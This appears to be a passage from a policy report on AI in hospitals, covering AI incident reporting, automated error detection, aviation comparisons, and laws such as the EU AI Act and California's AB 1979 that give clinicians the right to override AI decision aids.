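Hospitals don't yet have to follow the guidance to be accredited, and many may be unable to, according to the Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). According to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital technology staff, the Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification that assesses how an organisation manages AI rather than the products themselves. Reporting isn't one of its five areas, though the one on monitoring safety may cover it.

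Duke's health system, which manages more than 100 algorithms, takes reports of AI-related incidents through its ordinary safety reporting system. Staff can flag on a safety report that an algorithm was involved. A clinician who understands AI then joins the usual review, along with the people responsible for that tool. A separate inbox takes complaints that aren't safety events, such as a confusing display. The white paper also suggests that hospitals add a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that look odd.

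These changes are sensible because a nurse doesn't have to learn a new system and an expert can work out whether AI was to blame. But the flag depends on the nurse suspecting AI, which is the weakness Ratwani saw in MedStar's version. A hospital could avoid this by having the software automatically attach a list of the AI tools active in the patient's record at the time. Reviewers would then know which tools to check, even if the nurse blamed the pharmacist.

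In March 2026 Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's AI governance and co-wrote the white paper, said Duke was still introducing the flag, so it was too early to know whether it had increased reporting. The white paper also recommends that policymakers consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI errors. Without that protection, a hospital's lawyers have good reason to advise against sharing.

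### When software finds the incident

AI could also make it easier to learn about errors, including those unrelated to AI. The best evidence comes from older software with fixed rules. In 1998, Ashish Jha and colleagues compared three ways of finding patients harmed by drugs in a Boston hospital. A computer program searched for warning signs, such as an order for an antidote, and a reviewer checked what it found. Other reviewers read patients' charts, and staff could report cases. The three methods together found 617 cases. Chart review found 398 of them, the computer 275 and staff reports 23.

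Software can therefore find many more events than staff report, even if staff are no more willing to report and have no more time. It also finds different events. The computer missed more than half of the total, presumably including many in which a patient became confused or unsteady without an abnormal test result. A hospital that replaced staff reports with software would miss some events that only people notice.

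Modern language models can read clinical notes, so they might detect some of the symptoms that the 1998 program missed. But an AI scribe may now have written those notes. If the scribe leaves out a patient's complaint of dizziness, a second AI that searches the notes for drug side effects will miss it.

AI can also sort existing reports. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes a model that used public data to identify devices up to 12 months before the FDA recalled them, with few false alarms. Its developers had reported repeated problems with catheters, and as far as they knew, the FDA had only acknowledged their reports in writing. A tool that directed investigators to the most urgent reports could make reporting feel more worthwhile. However, the developers measured how well the model predicted recalls, not whether anyone acted sooner or reported more.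 A model that depends on reports also couldn't help with the 26 recalled AI devices that had no reports.

Finding the AI cases among all the FDA's reports is harder, because they are rare. Wang, Lyell and colleagues built text classifiers to find them, but Ong and colleagues found that automated text analysis wasn't accurate enough for their search. Suppose 1,000 of a million reports involve machine learning, and a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of those and 95 percent of the rest. It would find 950 of the machine learning reports but also wrongly flag 49,950 others, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged reports would involve machine learning. People would still have to check the 50,900 flagged reports, though that is far less reading than the full million.

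Good measurements of AI that drafts incident reports are hard to find. Kirwan's aviation experts expected such drafts to greatly increase the number of reports. A hospital could test this by giving the tool to a random half of its wards and having independent reviewers count the errors on every ward. If staff with the tool reported a larger share of their errors, including ones the software hadn't detected, the tool would have strengthened the habit of reporting. If they reported only what the software had already found, the tool would mostly have replaced that habit.

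### What aviation's reports record

Aviation has a mandatory scheme for listed events and confidential schemes for the rest, so a pilot has to make fewer judgements before filing a report. In Europe, for example, crews must report misreading an automated mode or a cockpit display in a way that could endanger the aircraft. A US pilot can report almost any safety concern to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names before adding reports to the public database. ECRI's service is also confidential, but it can't offer the immunity that many pilots get.

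Neither the European list nor the US system has a separate category for AI. But the US system's existing codes, unlike the FDA's, let analysts record whether a person or an automated system detected the problem, and mark software and automation as a contributing factor. Researchers can therefore study how often crews caught a problem that the automation missed, at least among the events that people chose to report.

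Hospitals could copy this without waiting for agreement on what counts as AI. On their forms, they could ask what the screen showed, what the person did about it, and who or what caught the mistake. A nurse can answer those questions without knowing whether the alert came from a neural network or a rule someone wrote.

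## Rules that give people the final say

Nurses who spot a machine's mistake can stop it only if the rules let them act on their doubts. Laws, contracts and hospital policies increasingly promise staff this authority. They are good evidence of what institutions have committed to, but staff may not have that authority in practice. After one sepsis alert at UC Davis, a nurse believed she needed a doctor's permission to skip a blood test, while the hospital said the test was only a recommendation.

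*Formal authority* is a written right to reject the machine's output. *Practical authority* is the ability to use that right when it matters, which takes time, information, skill and protection from reprisal. The questions in the table help to distinguish the two. An employer should ask the people who use the aid, because managers will tend to answer based on the policy.

| What an override needs | Question for staff | Sign that the authority exists only on paper |
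|---|---|---|
| A right | Whose permission do you need to reject the output? | Staff and managers give different answers |
| Time | How long do you have, and what else are you doing? | The aid acts before anyone can check |
| Information | What can you look at besides the output? | Nothing, or only the aid's own explanation |
| Skill | When did you last make this decision without the aid? | Nobody remembers, or new staff never have |
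| Protection | What happened to the last person who overrode it and was wrong? | Staff know of a punishment or expect one |

A bad answer in any row can make the right to the final say useless. The Patriot crews in Iraq had the right to hold their fire, but one crew had about a minute to decide and had learned to trust the system.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely.

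Article 26 applies to hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

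The hospital chooses who oversees the system. If it chooses a central team of sepsis nurses, Article 26 doesn't clearly guarantee anything to the bedside nurse who has to act on the alert.

Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to the national authorities once they have established that the AI system caused it or probably did, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, but not near misses, so if a nurse stops a lethal dose, the provider doesn't have to report it. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report injuries under the EU's medical device rules.

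Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before many of the Act's duties were due to start in August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that triages emergency patients is on the stand-alone list, so the earlier date applies. The postponement doesn't cover the chapter containing Article 73, but that article concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the other rules apply.

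The Omnibus also softened employers' duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too heavy for small firms. The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still have training, so the change mainly affects other staff who work with AI, possibly including that bedside nurse.

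A second change narrows the definition of "safety component", one of the main grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. The definition no longer covers an AI component that its provider intends solely for user assistance or convenience. Software that is itself a medical device can still be high-risk on another ground. But for other equipment, the provider's description of the product could help determine whether its users get the protection of Article 14.

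The Act has no specific protection for people who override a system and turn out to be wrong, but it extends the EU's whistleblower rules to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. A nurse who reported that a hospital had disabled the override button would be protected under those rules, while a nurse who overrode the system would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### The pilot in command

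Aviation has a simpler and much older rule. Under international and European law, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. Under US law, the pilot may also break the flight rules as far as necessary in an emergency that needs immediate action, but must explain why in writing if the regulator asks. The pilot's final authority applies to instructions from people as well as machines, although regulators have narrowed it for collision-avoidance advisories.

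The AI Act mostly doesn't apply to aviation directly. Under the Omnibus, aviation law will "in due course" take on requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These include the duty to design for human oversight, but not Article 26 or Article 73, so aviation's own rules will continue to cover training and incident reporting.

EASA has begun to write the matching requirements. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it proposed extending its guidance to Level 3. EASA's levels will be hard to reconcile with the old rule, which gives the pilot in command full authority, because at Level 2B the user has only partial authority. Regulators will have to rewrite the rule for such aircraft unless the pilot can take back any decision at any moment.

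EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements for designers in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The requirements have no legal force. Kirwan derived them by comparing existing design requirements with the demands future AI assistants would place on people, then applied them to three prototypes. They go further than EASA's guidance by also covering organisational practices, staff competence and wellbeing, which affect whether people notice an AI's errors.

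In the same paper, Kirwan argues that no amount of classroom training will let pilots follow the reasoning of a complex AI, so the system itself must explain its advice. If that is right, a rule that requires only training leaves pilots unable to judge the advice they are entitled to reject. The design teams found the requirements acceptable and useful, but that doesn't show that pilots override bad advice more often when designers follow the requirements.

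The prototypes also show that the same statement of formal authority can cover different arrangements. Kirwan describes the human as "in charge" with both the startle assistant, which only directs the pilot's attention, and the tower assistant, which acts unless the controller objects in time.

### California signed one bill and vetoed another

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, a bill meant to protect clinicians' judgement, but vetoed AB 2575, which was meant to protect the clinicians who exercised that judgement. The California Nurses Association had sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575.

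AB 1979 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a decision aid's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. By July, the Board described a duty to take "reasonable steps" so that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), keeps the weaker duty.

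A hospital could have broken the April version if its doctors approved recommendations without exercising independent judgement, whereas under the signed version it may be enough that they could have exercised it. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) therefore overstates the law by summarising it as requiring clinicians to exercise independent judgement. The stricter April wording also had a problem, because hospitals would probably have tried to prove independent judgement by making doctors tick a box.

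The law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. It is unclear whether the ban will stop anything hospitals do now. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported that spokespeople for the bill's author and for the union gave no examples of a current use it would prohibit.

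The law is also limited to AI systems, so a hospital could argue that it doesn't cover an older alert that follows a fixed rule, even if the alert gives the nurse the same orders. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that opponents had complained that the definition of AI was too broad and could cover widely used tools that were already regulated.

The final text of AB 2575, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker's override of a decision aid or reliance on it. Workers would still have had to meet professional standards and follow the hospital's procedures, except any that required them to defer to the aid.

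The dispute at St. Rose in Nevada, where Adam Hart refused to give fluid to a dialysis patient, shows how hard this line would be to draw. A protocol of "give fluid when the AI raises an alert" requires staff to defer to the aid. A protocol of "give fluid to patients with suspected sepsis" looks like an ordinary medical procedure, but the alert may be the only reason anyone suspects sepsis.

Newsom objected that the "solely" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced the law, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The first objection is strong because a manager who wanted to punish a nurse for an override could usually cite another reason, such as notes written up late. Under the bill, the commissioner would not have had to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, which partly addressed the second objection. But an employer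 could have argued that it disciplined the nurse for bad care, and the commissioner could hardly have assessed that argument without forming some view of the care.

Kaiser and the California Hospital Association told reporters that clinicians make or should make the final decision. The hospital association and the state's medical association were neutral on AB 1979 after its author narrowed it, but both opposed AB 2575 in April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). The April version was broader and would have required employers to tell staff that they could override the aid, among many other disclosures, so the associations may have objected mainly to the paperwork. Still, hospitals accepted a general promise of clinical judgement more easily than a specific limit on what they could do to staff who exercised that judgement.

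A third law, SB 947, may give nurses back some of the protection they lost. According to Holland & Knight, from July 2027 California employers can't discipline or dismiss anyone based only on software output. A person must find other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This could help a nurse whom monitoring software flags for dismissing alerts too quickly, if the supervisor does more than agree with the software.

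### The federal bill, union contracts and the nurses' consensus

The most complete set of protections is in the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that hasn't become law. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on October 9, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

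The bill would require employers to let health professionals override an aid "in a timely manner" when they judge it right for the patient, and to teach staff how to override and when doing so is appropriate. The definition of an aid includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines, so the right would cover many older alerts as well as machine learning.

The ban on reprisals is also wider than California's would have been. It covers worse schedules, bad reviews and lost promotions as well as dismissal. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for repeat violations, and workers could sue.

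The U.S. Senate bill would also bar employers from sharing data on how often a particular professional overrode the aid, the kind of record that makes nurses feel watched. But the ban has an exception for malpractice cases, where clinicians may fear those data most. A doctor deciding whether to reject an alert would still know that a patient's lawyer could see the record.

Each employer would also need a committee on decision aids, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a place for any union. It would meet every quarter and suggest improvements. A union contract term like the one nurses used at UC Davis gives staff a say before an aid arrives, but a hospital also needs a rule on whether a nurse may reject an alert during a shift.

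The American Nurses Association brought together nursing leaders on April 22, 2026 and published their consensus. The leaders named unclear accountability, overreliance on AI outputs and the lack of nursing-specific standards among the main risks. Their proposals include nurse-led guardrails, a practical guide to AI for nurses, and more training. The findings are professional judgement and don't bind employers, but state boards and hospitals could turn them into rules.

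| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Right to reject the output | Training | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Will apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for assigned overseers | Yes, for assigned overseers | Only for reporting breaches of the Act |
| Pilot in command's authority | In force | Yes, with narrow limits | Under separate licensing rules | Not in the rule itself |
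| California AB 1979 | Will apply from January 1, 2027 | "Reasonable steps" to preserve judgement | None specified | None specified |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed | Declared as state policy | None in the final text | Yes, if the override was the only reason |
| Right to Override Act | Introduced, not law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these rules guarantees staff a minimum amount of time to check the AI's output. The breast radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed were free to investigate the AI's marks but rarely had time.

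### Whether a person should keep the final decision

People at the bedside know things the software doesn't, as Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. This is a better argument for giving them the final say than public support, which doesn't show that the arrangement is safe. Supporters of these rules, however, take it for granted that a person should decide. "Most Californians want their nurse—not a robot—making the final call," said Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, in a National Nurses United statement.

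Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated teaching centre, expects clinicians to share authority with algorithms that are more accurate than they are. At a 2025 symposium covered by Penn LDI, a health economics institute, Rodman distinguished a human *in the loop*, who controls each decision, from a human *on the loop*, who supervises while the AI does the tasks it is good at. Rodman argued that keeping people in the loop erodes their skills, wastes time and can't meet demand, and said that in one field after another, people given an AI system perform worse than the AI alone.

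One of Rodman's examples came from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where reviewers rated 77 percent of an AI's treatment recommendations as optimal, compared with 67 percent of doctors' decisions. This is good evidence that the AI gave better advice on average, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say. Suppose doctors change the AI's advice for 30 patients in 100, improving it for 10 and making it worse for 20. The share of optimal decisions would fall from 77 to 67 percent. Removing the doctors' veto would restore the 10 points but also lose the 10 corrections. If those corrections prevent deaths while the 20 mistakes mean a slightly worse choice of antibiotic, the veto is worth keeping.

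The 2009 crash of Air France 447, another of Penn LDI's examples, is better evidence for Bainbridge's point about lost practice than for the conclusion Penn LDI draws. Penn LDI describes the pilots as overruling an autopilot's instruction to level out, but the autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving a startled crew to fly by hand at high altitude. The crew responded wrongly and continued to do so despite a stall warning.

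Supervising from a distance could make that problem worse, because the supervisor practises even less. Checking a small sample of cases afterwards doesn't solve this, because it misses most harmful decisions. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions and 10 are harmful, a doctor who reviews a random 50 will find an average of 0.5 harmful ones. Such reviews can reveal a recurring fault, but they don't help most of the patients harmed in the meantime.

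Critics of human primacy have a stronger point about how it works in practice. An article in The Lancet in June 2026 argued that a human in the loop is often symbolic reassurance, and the results from the Ohio nursing students and the Kenyan clinics fit this. But the human check isn't always symbolic, since the doctors in Festor's simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses.

Requiring approval for everything could make the check more of a formality. A clinician who must approve 200 outputs in an eight-hour shift, and spends two minutes on each, has 80 minutes left for all other work, so most people would start to skim. When Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy, he similarly objected that it required direct approval of even routine screening decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

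A symbolic check also puts the person doing it in Elish's moral crumple zone. Rodman called liability the biggest obstacle to change, because it all rests with the individual clinician and there is no system for shifting it. AB 2575 would have shifted a little of it by preventing companies that made or deployed an aid from escaping liability on the grounds that a clinician's failure to override it caused the harm. The nurses' union wanted this so that clinicians could keep control without taking the blame for the machine. Rodman, who wants liability to move so that clinicians can give up some control, could support the same reform.

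The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Rodman rejects fully autonomous medicine and thinks hospitals must begin with a human in the loop and loosen control gradually. The union accepts that AI may help its members, according to Tech Policy Press. They disagree about which decisions a person must approve in advance. An average accuracy score isn't enough to settle this without some information about which errors people catch.

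### Whether an override right changes what staff do

No one can yet tell from experience whether the new rights work. AB 1979 hasn't taken effect, the AI Act's oversight duties are at least a year away, and the federal bill isn't law. Pilots have long had final authority almost everywhere, so there is no obvious group of pilots without it for comparison.

California offers an unusual chance to test whether the law changes how staff respond to the software, because many hospital groups use the same software in several states. Researchers could compare staff responses in California and elsewhere, before and after January 1. Independent reviewers would need to judge a sample of the outputs, because overriding the software more often isn't always safer. Researchers would also need to ask nurses whether they think they need permission to override it, and from whom. If the answers don't change,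 the law probably hasn't affected practice on the ward. Hospitals that want a baseline have until the end of December to collect it.
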